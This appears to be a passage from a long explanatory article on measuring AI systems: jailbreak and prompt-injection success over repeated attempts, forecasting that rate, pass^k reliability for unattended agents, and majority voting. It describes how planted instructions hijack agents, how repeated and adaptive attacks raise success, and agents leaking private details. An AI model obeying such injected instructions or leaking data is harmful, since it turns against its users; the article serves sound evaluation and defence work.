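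Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the baseline 50 attempts, at a temperature of 2.0, which is far above normal. The unaltered requests then scored 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had a published score of 0.88 on this model, and most of the others they examined were below 0.6. The original study used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but the result makes it doubtful that most of these methods achieved more than repetition would have. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any new jailbreak scored over k attempts with k repetitions of the plain request.

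The 0.83 is a poor measure of danger, though, because many of the 160 requests are not harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues themselves point out. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be perfectly acceptable in two. The score counts an answer to a harmless request as a failure, even though the model should answer it.

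In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 2-7B, using 50 requests from AdvBench, an established set of harmful requests. They sent each request 100 times with the same wording, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, and applied three judges to the answers. The first accepted any answer that contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The third was a larger model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and gave zero to refusals.

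| Judge | Requests with a success, 1 answer each | Requests with a success, 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Stricter model-based judge | 0% | 50% |

With one answer per request, the model looks perfectly safe under every judge. With 100, the attack appears to succeed on anywhere from half the requests to all of them, depending on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Keyword matching accepts such answers because they contain no refusal, and each of the 100 answers is another chance for this error. One of the researchers read through the answers and put the true figure at about 42%, close to the strictest judge's, which they call an informal estimate based on subjective judgment.

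Even 42% is well above zero. If every request had the same success rate, a rate of about 0.7% per answer would produce an ASR@100 of 50%. A test with one answer to each of 50 requests would then find no failures about seven times in ten. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis, partly because some of the extra successes may be errors by the judge. The experiment also used Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so it doesn't directly show how current models would do.

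The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna-7B, another small model, a method that could generate up to 25 answers per request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for a method that generated only one. When Nguyen and colleagues set the limit at five candidate answers for both, the first method fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The new limit also changed how the first method searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers recommend publishing a curve of success against the number of attempts, which would let readers find the success rate for any number of attempts.

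### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring such a curve for 159 harmful requests, at 1,000 attempts each, requires generating and judging 159,000 answers. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The standard pass@k estimator can't do this because it needs at least k attempts per request.

Calculating each request's chance of success in 1,000 attempts from its observed success rate, then averaging across requests, tends to give too low an estimate because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

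Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely. They can then treat zero successes in 100 attempts as evidence that a request's success rate is low, without assuming that it is exactly zero.

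For small p, the density of a beta distribution behaves like p^(α−1). This is the condition that Schaeffer and colleagues gave for a power law, with α in place of their b. The average chance that all N attempts fail is therefore roughly a constant times N^(−α) when N is large. If n is the number of attempts already made, dividing the expression for N by the one for n removes the constant and leaves the forecast:

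ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an evaluator measures an ASR@100 of 40% and estimates α at 0.4. The safeguard held on 60% of goals through 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies that share by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.40, which leaves 24%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is 76%.

A smaller α means that more of the requests have success rates close to zero, so extra attempts help the attacker less. With the same ASR@100, the forecast would be 62% for an α of 0.2 and 90% for an α of 0.8. (Feng and colleagues say at one point that risk grows fast when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.) The formula can also be used to calculate how many attempts a given success rate requires. To reach 95% of the goals, the attacker in the first example would need about 50,000 attempts, or about 2,200 if α were 0.8.

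Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 requests, using all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Their abstract gives a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points for ASR@1000, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. The introduction gives 1.25 for what seems to be the same test, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66, so that is the figure to use. With only 40 of the requests, the error rose to about 2.9 points.

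This is an impressive result for such a simple formula, but the test was fairly easy. The true ASR@1000 was above 97% in six of the twelve combinations, where the forecast had little room to be too low, and it was never below 72%. We don't yet know how well the method would work on a strong safeguard, with an ASR@1000 of perhaps 5%. The forecast was also too low in nine of the twelve cases, by as much as 6 points, which would make a system look safer than it is.

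The formula's assumption of a beta distribution also matters more as N grows. It gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR@N approaches 100%. If a filter outside the model blocks some requests on every attempt, the true curve will level off while the forecast keeps rising. Feng and colleagues add that α and β describe one set of requests, with one attacker, target model and judge, so an evaluator who changes any of these has to estimate them again.

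### Prompt injection, by number of attempts

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker is usually not the user. They put instructions into something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. Success is often easier to judge here than with harmful advice, because the agent either carries out the malicious task or doesn't.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average attack success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

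Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on testing each model, give results at several attempt counts. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark built from attacks submitted to a competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat published a similar series for Opus 4.6, taken from its February 2026 system card, for tests in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface.

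The last column of this table shows what repeated attempts would have achieved if they were independent and every case had the average success rate:

| Model and test | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts | From the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 | practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
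| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | practically 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Only the last two rows compare different models on the same test, so the table can't rank all its models. In every row, repetition helped the attacker a lot, but less than the average success rate would suggest. In about a fifth of the cases in CAISI's test, the agent must have rarely or never followed the malicious instructions.

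How much safer one model is than another also depends on k. GPT-5.6 Sol was about fifteen times as likely as Opus 5 to fall for an attack on one attempt, and ten times as likely within 15 attempts. A ranking can also reverse as k grows. Of two attack methods that Feng and colleagues used on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts.

Two other tests in the Opus 5 card show that the success rate per attempt can be a poor guide to ASR@200. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the computer-use attempts succeeded. The coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, whereas all the computer-use successes, about 15, came from a single scenario. ASR@200 was therefore 33% for coding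 and 7% for computer use. Applying the average rate to every scenario would have predicted about two thirds in both tests.

The two patterns might call for different fixes. A developer could examine the one bad computer-use scenario and perhaps fix it. The coding test had 13 weak points, and attacks on each succeeded less than 2% of the time on average, so most would be easy to miss with only a few attempts.

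But counts of broken scenarios are noisy. When Anthropic switched on an extra safeguard for another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attack attempts in coding scenarios fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The safeguard probably didn't make the model easier to attack. A scenario counts as broken after a single success in 200 attempts, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the count by several scenarios.

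Few developers publish figures like these. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models, and found that only Anthropic's showed how the attack success rate grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, and Google published no test of prompt injection for its models.

At the other extreme, when the number of attempts is very large, a score that only records whether any attack worked may not distinguish between models. In a public competition that CAISI analysed with Gray Swan and others, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so none of the 13 is immune, but the score is the same for the most resistant model and the least.

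Averages over goals also hide how much each success would matter. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. An attacker who only wants the files gains nothing from getting the agent to send an email. The success rates differed widely between tasks, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

### When ASR@k overstates the danger

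Using ASR@k assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. In many attacks they can, as when a thief sees that the money has arrived. But somebody who asks for instructions they don't understand may receive one correct answer and several wrong ones, with no safe way to test them.

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 95 are refusals, four are plausible but wrong, and one is right. The judge in a safety test would record a success. The attacker can discard the refusals, but a random choice among the remaining five answers is right only 20% of the time. Because the attacker has to pick one output from k attempts, their chance of ending up with the right answer is at most ASR@k and may be far below it.

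How far below depends on what the attacker is trying to recognise. In Huang and colleagues' test with 392 answers, a scoring model chose the answer and a separate judge decided whether it counted. Chouldechova and colleagues found that having the judge also choose the answer would have raised the score only modestly. So software can find a compliant answer quite reliably without access to the judge. But both models were trained to recognise harmful compliance, and neither checked whether the instructions would work. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, all 50 requests got an answer without a refusal, but manual review found a real success for only about 21.

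Some misuse also requires at least one success on each of several questions. If a project depends on five answers and an attacker has a 63% chance of obtaining each within 100 attempts, the chance of obtaining all five is about 10%, assuming independence. An evaluator could account for this by counting only a completed project as a success.

Detection can reduce the danger more than any of this. The formula for ASR@k lets the attacker fail as often as they like, but a provider that notices a string of suspicious requests can close the account. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that each failure carries a 5% chance of being blocked for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then:

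0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

Without blocking, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of success, and more attempts would raise it further. With blocking, the chance never exceeds 17%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. This calculation assumes that a blocked attacker can't come back, which a provider may not be able to enforce. If people can run the model on their own computers, no provider is monitoring their attempts.

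Anthropic describes the threat model in its own tests as "deliberately permissive", because the automated attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target's system is set up, and each extra attempt raises their chance of being noticed. CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts for applications where an attacker could make them, and points out that the risk grows when those attempts cost little.

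### When ASR@k understates it

An attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than one who repeats the same attempt. If an evaluator measures ASR@k by running one fixed attack k times, the score doesn't account for what an attacker could learn from earlier failures.

CAISI's tests give some idea of how large this effect can be. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the agent's tasks and holding out others for testing. On the held-out tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in three other simulated settings that the team had not used to develop it.

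The gain from 11% to 81% is much larger than the gain from 57% to 80% that the same testers got by repeating attacks 25 times, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks. An evaluator who had only repeated the old attacks could have concluded that the newer model was well protected.

k also doesn't include the work of developing the new attacks. The testers may have made hundreds of attempts during development, but the 81% is a rate for attempts on new tasks afterwards. Similarly, Huang and colleagues counted the existing jailbreak method as one attempt per request, although it had first gone through 500 rounds of optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an equal number of answers doesn't mean an equal amount of computing. Two attackers with the same k may have spent very different amounts of money and time, so a threat model needs to specify how much preparation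 it allows.

Anthropic tries to account for learning by using attackers that adapt, because it says fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Its coding test does this only in part. The automated attacker had learned by attacking earlier models in the same 40 scenarios that were then used to test Opus 5. Knowing the scenarios gave it an advantage that a real attacker would seldom have, but an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might find weaknesses that the earlier models did not share. For previous models, Anthropic also reported results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card was published.

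## Can the system be left to work unattended?

In unattended use, no person or test checks an output before it takes effect. If a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds this way, any wrong refunds reach customers too. By contrast, a mathematician can discard failed proofs, and an attacker can often ignore nine refusals if the tenth attempt works.

Pass^k fits unattended work because it requires every attempt to succeed. Suppose an agent reconciles a supplier's invoices every Friday and gets the job right 95% of the time. If the weeks are independent, its chance of ten correct weeks in a row is 60%, and its chance of a whole year without an error is 7%. Its pass@10 is practically 100%, but that is only the chance that at least one of the ten weeks goes well.

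### A simulated shop

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, tests an agent in conversations where a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent has tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and a document with the shop's rules, which allow one return or one exchange per delivered order, but not both.

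Each instruction must allow only one correct outcome, so that a program can check it. In Mei Davis's task, returning the water bottle must be the only change to the database, and the agent's messages must contain both 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise go in any direction. To repeat the task, the evaluators start again with the same instruction and database. The customer's wording still varies between runs because the model playing her is sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

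Even GPT-4o, the best of the models tested in 2024, had a pass^8 of just under 25% on the retail tasks. (The notation is easy to mix up. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, give this figure as "25% pass@8", but GPT-4o's pass@8 can't be lower than its pass@1 of 61.2%.)

Yao and colleagues also read 40 of GPT-4o's failed retail conversations. They traced four failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which they then fixed. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or entered an order detail incorrectly. One customer asked for a less bright lamp and approved the wrong one without checking its features, as a real customer might. Another wanted the wrong addresses in all her orders corrected, but the agent stopped after looking at one order. In a real shop, both mistakes would have taken effect before anybody noticed them.

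### Everyday tasks, three times each

GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models in November 2026 on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or answering a message from a clinic. The tasks were derived from more than 10 million real requests to personal AI assistants. Each comes with a folder of typically almost 200 files, including emails, receipts and calendar entries, some of which are out of date or contradict one another. For 90 of the tasks, a judge model checks the result against a list of criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets every one.

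GPT-6 Astra came first, with a pass@1 of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. Because it attempted each task exactly three times, we can use these scores to calculate the share of tasks it solved three times, twice, once or never.

Pass^3 is the share of tasks with three successes, and the 24.9% missing from pass@3 is the share with none. That leaves 26.3% with one or two. These mixed tasks have to account for the 13.7 points by which pass@1 exceeds pass^3. A task that passed twice contributes two thirds of its share to pass@1, and a task that passed once contributes one third. The only split that fits is 14.8% with two successes and 11.5% with one:

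| Successes in three attempts | Share of tasks | Share of all failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | none |
| 2 | 14.8% | 13% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 20% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 66% |

The "tasks" in the table are sets of three attempts, 1,500 in all, because the scores are averages over five scaffolds and three levels of reasoning effort. The system could pass the same task three times in one scaffold and never in another.

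Somebody deploying the agent would want to treat the four groups differently. The tasks that passed three times are candidates for unattended use, but three passes are weak evidence. A task with an 80% success rate passes three times in a row about half the time. (How many runs it would take to certify a task as reliable is a separate question.)

The tasks that the agent passed twice are the most likely to mislead a firm. If the firm tries such a task once before deployment, it will probably see a success, but about a third of the real runs will fail. The agent can evidently do the tasks it passed once, so it may be useful there to somebody who can recognise a good result, but most of its unattended output on those tasks would be wrong.

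The tasks that the agent never passed account for two thirds of all the failures. Failing a task every time does less damage than failing it too rarely for anyone to notice. These tasks are also the easiest to deal with if the firm finds them in testing, because it can give them to its staff.

The same figures show how far a single successful trial can be trusted. If two attempts are chosen at random from a set of three, both are successes every time in sets with three passes and a third of the time in sets with two, which is 53.7% of the time overall. Since 62.5% of single attempts succeed, a task that passed one trial would pass the next 86% of the time (53.7/62.5) and fail about one time in seven.

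Some of this inconsistency comes from the judge. When Koc and colleagues had it repeatedly grade the same 40 outputs, six received both a pass and a fail. False fails lower pass^k because each repetition is another chance for the judge to reject correct work. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of correct outputs, a perfect agent would have a pass^3 of 86% and a pass^8 of 66%. τ-bench mostly avoids this by comparing databases, which gives the same verdict every time.

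Two models can also rank differently on pass^3 than on pass@1. Muse Wonder Full, from Meta, had a slightly higher pass@1 than Claude Opus 5.5 (47.4% against 47.0%) but a lower pass^3 (26.0% against 29.4%). The difference in pass@1 is far too small to matter, but the difference in pass^3 is a modest reason to prefer Opus for unattended work.

### Is reliability improving, and does it survive longer tasks?

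Researchers at Princeton University found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, while reliability improved only a little. Their measure of reliability includes repeated success, how well an agent handles changes in its instructions, and whether it can predict its own failures. Reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and hardly at all on open-ended tasks.

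Princeton researchers also found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Part of the explanation may also be that small models fail some tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure, which is a reason to prefer it to measures that only record whether runs agree.

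Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, three attempts at each task. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

The size of the decline depended on the kind of work. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average coding score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person about an hour may need only four to eight actions from an agent, such as reading or writing a file, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25. So the number of actions probably matters more than how long a person would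 take.

The agent that looks safest to leave unattended on short tasks may not be the safest on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but its rate fell to 66.7% on the longest. MiniMax M2.5 scored a point lower on the shortest tasks but 82.8% on the longest.

Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" using pass^k, but the curves they plot show pass@1. These curves show that models fail more often on longer tasks, but not whether this is because the models become erratic or because more of the tasks are ones they can never do.

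They also argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, Qwen3 30B's success rate should have dropped from 75.8% to 33%, but it dropped to 22.2%. On the same assumption, DeepSeek V3's success rate should have dropped from 92.9% to 74%, but it dropped only to 84.8%. The argument seems to hold for some of the weaker models but not for the strongest.

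METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls to a chosen level. In November 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the task length fell to 27 minutes, a reduction by a factor of almost 11. METR has since replaced the set of tasks behind these estimates, so they are best read as an illustration of how much a stricter success requirement can shorten the tasks a system can handle.

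Even an 80% success rate is low for unattended work. An agent with that rate on each of ten independent tasks would complete all ten only 11% of the time. METR's two thresholds are also success rates averaged over many tasks, so they don't show how consistently an agent completes any one task.

### Ten customers bring ten different tasks

A pass^k that stays constant as tasks get longer isn't enough to show that a system is ready for production. Khanal and colleagues describe a model with this pattern as "production-safe", but they recognise that a model that fails nearly everything also has a flat curve. It is more plausible that a system with a high enough pass^k is ready, but that depends on what the system will be asked to do k times.

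Pass^8 on τ-bench is the chance of handling the same customer's request correctly eight times, starting from the same database each time. A real shop serves eight customers with different requests. If each request is an independent draw from the same mix, the chance of serving all eight correctly is the average success rate, pass@1, raised to the eighth power. That calculation gives the wrong value for pass^8 because pass^8 repeats the same request.

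| System and test | Same task k times | k different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail, k = 8 | just under 25% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench, k = 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Repeating one task gives a higher figure than running different tasks, because an easy task stays easy, while a run of different tasks is likely to include a hard one sooner or later. So pass^k overstates the chance of an unbroken run of successes when customers ask for different things, and the overstatement grows with k. Real requests fall between these two cases. For instance, if a delivery firm loses a vanload of parcels, many customers will ask for the same thing on the same day.

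A shop with thousands of customers may not care much about unbroken runs. Some requests will fail, and the shop needs to know how many, which it can estimate from pass@1. At GPT-4o's success rate of 61.2%, an average of 388 out of 1,000 requests will fail, whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few types of request.

Pass^k adds information about that concentration. Suppose two agents each have a pass@1 of 90%, so each would fail about 100 of 1,000 customers if left unattended. The first has a 10% chance of failing at any request, so its pass^10 is 35%. The second always fails when a customer wants to split a payment between two cards, which happens in a tenth of all requests, and never fails otherwise, so its pass^10 is 90%.

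If the shop sends split payments to its staff, the second agent can handle everything else without errors. No such rule would help with the first agent. But if the shop does nothing, the second agent will fail the same people every time they come back, even though its pass^10 is high.

### Some failures matter much more than others

ShellBench's dinner task asks the agent to choose one restaurant for four people with different diets, travel times and budgets, and to name the files that determined the choice. Of 531 attempts across all models, 522 chose the right restaurant. Only 152 passed, mostly because 331 attempts failed only for not naming the required files. In another task, on freight charges, 214 of 531 attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Pass^3 doesn't distinguish between omitting a file name and recommending a duplicate payment.

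A user who only wants somewhere to eat might accept nearly all the dinner attempts. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and handling out-of-date information, GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. Some of those criteria matter, though, because a user who relies on an out-of-date listing could arrive at a closed restaurant. A firm has to decide which mistakes it can accept before it uses pass^k to judge whether an agent is ready.

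Trusting an agent because its pass^k is high is more dangerous than rejecting one because its pass^k is low, since pass^k doesn't measure the cost of a failure. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of its tasks and each failure costs $2, while another fails on 0.1% and each failure costs $5,000. Their values of pass^10 are 35% and 99%. But failures cost an average of 20 cents per task for the first agent and $5 for the second, so the agent with the higher pass^10 is 25 times as expensive to leave unattended.

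Serious failures can also occur in work that looks correct. ShellBench has separate criteria for safety, such as not revealing private information. In the clinic task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment but must not mention it in the reply. A user who checked only that the appointment was suitable would miss such a disclosure. GPT-6 Astra failed at least one safety criterion in 9.4% of all its attempts, and in 6.5% of the attempts that met every criterion for correctness.

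These rates are hard to translate into harm. In the part of the benchmark chosen for public release, the most frequently failed safety criterion concerns cover for a child's school pickup, and an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails it. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict of safe or unsafe is too coarse to measure real consequences. In Princeton's results, recent models broke safety rules less often overall than earlier ones, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

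An evaluator can partly solve this problem by calculating pass^k separately for serious failures, counting every attempt without one as a success. Somebody then has to sort the failures by severity, and a serious failure that happens once in a thousand attempts will rarely appear in a test with three attempts per task.

### The same request in different words

Evaluators measuring pass^k usually give the agent the same instruction each time, but customers word their requests differently. Researchers at Princeton found that most agents coped well with technical faults, but some were much more sensitive than others to superficial changes in an instruction's wording. An agent could therefore succeed in all ten attempts with one wording and fail with another. τ-bench is less exposed to this problem because its simulated customer improvises, though it always starts from the same written instruction.

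*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four that are closely related but deliberately varied. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

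The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. But they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, a stricter score that requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. Even the best model failed on about one in 13 families of related questions. All five scored 100% on the corresponding version of pass@4, so they could solve every family.

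Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, but they do show which kinds of failure to expect. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. A firm whose agent never processes images faces less risk from these failures than the headline score suggests.

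Changes in the surrounding software, or scaffold, can matter as much as changes in wording. On the same ShellBench tasks, Muse Wonder Full had a pass^3 of 35.7% in the Pi scaffold and 13.7% in Claude Code. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its runs left no files, compared with under 0.5% in any of the other four scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 ranged from 37.7% to 54.7% across scaffolds. A firm that reads a published pass^k and then runs the model in its own scaffold may get a quite different result.

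### Copies that fail together

A firm may run a thousand copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and provider. A fault in any of these can affect every copy at once, whereas when a person makes a mistake, their colleagues usually don't make it too.

Khanal and colleagues replaced five of the model setups they had planned to use before running their main study. Two relied on a single provider, which returned errors throughout the full run. The other three were free models that used up their daily quotas after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their success rates. Replacing the setups made sense for comparing models, but a business that depended on one of them would have been left without a working agent that day.

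Pass^k can favour the system with the worse kind of failure. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests a day with an average success rate of 99%. One makes about ten unrelated mistakes every day. The other works perfectly for 99 days and then gets all 1,000 requests wrong on the hundredth, perhaps because someone introduced an error into the shop's rules. If an evaluator chooses a day at random and runs ten attempts, the expected pass^10 is about 90% for the first agent and 99% for the second. On most days, the evaluator would see no failures from the second agent.

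Ten scattered mistakes are usually easier to fix than a thousand simultaneous ones. Repeating the test more times on the same day wouldn't distinguish the two patterns, because the cause that the evaluator needs to vary would be the same in every run. Repeating it at intervals, as Princeton recommends, is more likely to catch a fault that causes many mistakes at once. Capping the refunds the agents can issue each hour would limit the damage from faults that the tests miss.

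### If somebody can retry or check

We have assumed so far that every failure takes effect. For many jobs, though, the work need not be unattended, and a firm can do without a high pass^k because it can run failed tasks again or have somebody review the results. How much a retry or a review helps depends on the details.

When GPT-6 Astra fails a ShellBench task, its next attempt at that task succeeds only 23% of the time. One retry would raise the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 71.3%, and a second would raise it to 75.1%, which together would fix a third of the failures. The rest would need a person or a better agent, since they are mostly tasks that this agent fails repeatedly.

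Retrying also requires the firm to notice the failure and undo it. Yao and colleagues excluded agents that learn from a failed attempt and try again, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

A human reviewer can stop a bad output before it does anything. Suppose an agent with a 62.5% success rate produces 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer approves every correct one and catches 90% of the wrong ones. Of the 375 wrong outputs, about 38 get through, which is 6% of the outputs the firm uses. That may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the figure rises to 23%.

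Catching 90% could be hard work. A reviewer who reads only the agent's recommendation in the dinner task can't tell that one of the restaurants is closed that evening for a private event. The evidence is in an email among the 180 files, and an older web page in the same folder shows the restaurant as open. The reviewer has to repeat much of the search to check the recommendation. Koc and colleagues suggest that future studies have reviewers record what they needed to check or correct before they could use each result. Those records would be better evidence than pass^3 of whether the agent saves labour.

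Pass^k alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is ready for production. An agent with a low pass^k can be ready if its work is easy to check and undo, and one with a high pass^k may not be if its rare failures are very damaging or affect every customer at once. The score is most informative when a firm plans to automate the same job repeatedly under stable conditions, as with the Friday invoices, but the firm still needs to know how much a bad week would cost.

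If agents could identify which of their results needed checking, a firm could review those and let the others through. Princeton researchers found that recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, so an agent that claims to be right 80% of the time may well be. But that estimate doesn't show a reviewer which results are wrong, and models haven't become consistently better at telling the tasks they will complete from the ones they won't. On some benchmarks they have become worse.

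## What does a user get when nothing can check the answers?

Suppose someone asks a language model ten times how much tax they owe and gets four different figures. The model's pass@10 on that question may be close to 100%, but this doesn't help a user who can't tell which figure is right. They can act on only one answer, so what matters is how often the one they choose is correct, which depends on how they choose it. When answers are short enough to compare, the usual method is majority voting.

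### How the vote works

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting for language models under the name self-consistency. The software samples k outputs from the model for the same question, at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning can vary. It extracts only the final answer from each output, for example by taking the first number after "The answer is". It then converts the answers to a standard form, so that "$18" and "18.00" count as the same, and returns the most frequent one.

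Majority voting needs no answer key, second model or extra training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single output at temperature 0 and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 outputs per question. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to outputs to which the model assigned higher probability. With the probabilities adjusted for output length, the weighted vote scored 74.1%, no better than simple counting.

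Voting can help only when there are at least three attempts. If two attempts agree, the vote changes nothing, and if they disagree, it is a tie. Breaking ties at random gives the same average accuracy as a single attempt, and a worse rule can lower it. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports that voting accuracy collapsed at k = 2 for this reason.

### When the most common answer is right

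As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it on a single attempt. With enough attempts, the majority vote is therefore correct exactly when the correct answer is the single most likely one, as *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

Knowing p doesn't settle this. Take two questions, each with p = 0.30. On one, the wrong attempts are scattered over seven different answers, with a probability of 0.10 each. On the other, a single popular wrong answer has a probability of 0.50, and two more have 0.10 each. If the software breaks ties at random, the results are:

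| Attempts | pass@k, either question | Vote, scattered wrong answers | Vote, one popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 57% | 23% |
| 100 | practically 100% | over 99% | about 1% |

Wang and colleagues expected wrong answers to be scattered in most cases, because different mistakes in reasoning should lead to different answers. But some questions tend to draw the same wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. If a model usually makes this kind of mistake, extra attempts will only make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

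How many attempts the vote needs depends on the lead of the most likely answer over the next. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee. If there are s possible answers and the lead is γ, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least:

1 − (s − 1) × e^(−kγ²/2)

For the question with scattered wrong answers, s is 8 and γ is 0.20, so the formula guarantees 95% from about 250 attempts. This bound is cautious, and about 60 attempts are enough. The γ² term is the useful part because it shows that an answer with half the lead needs roughly four times as many attempts.

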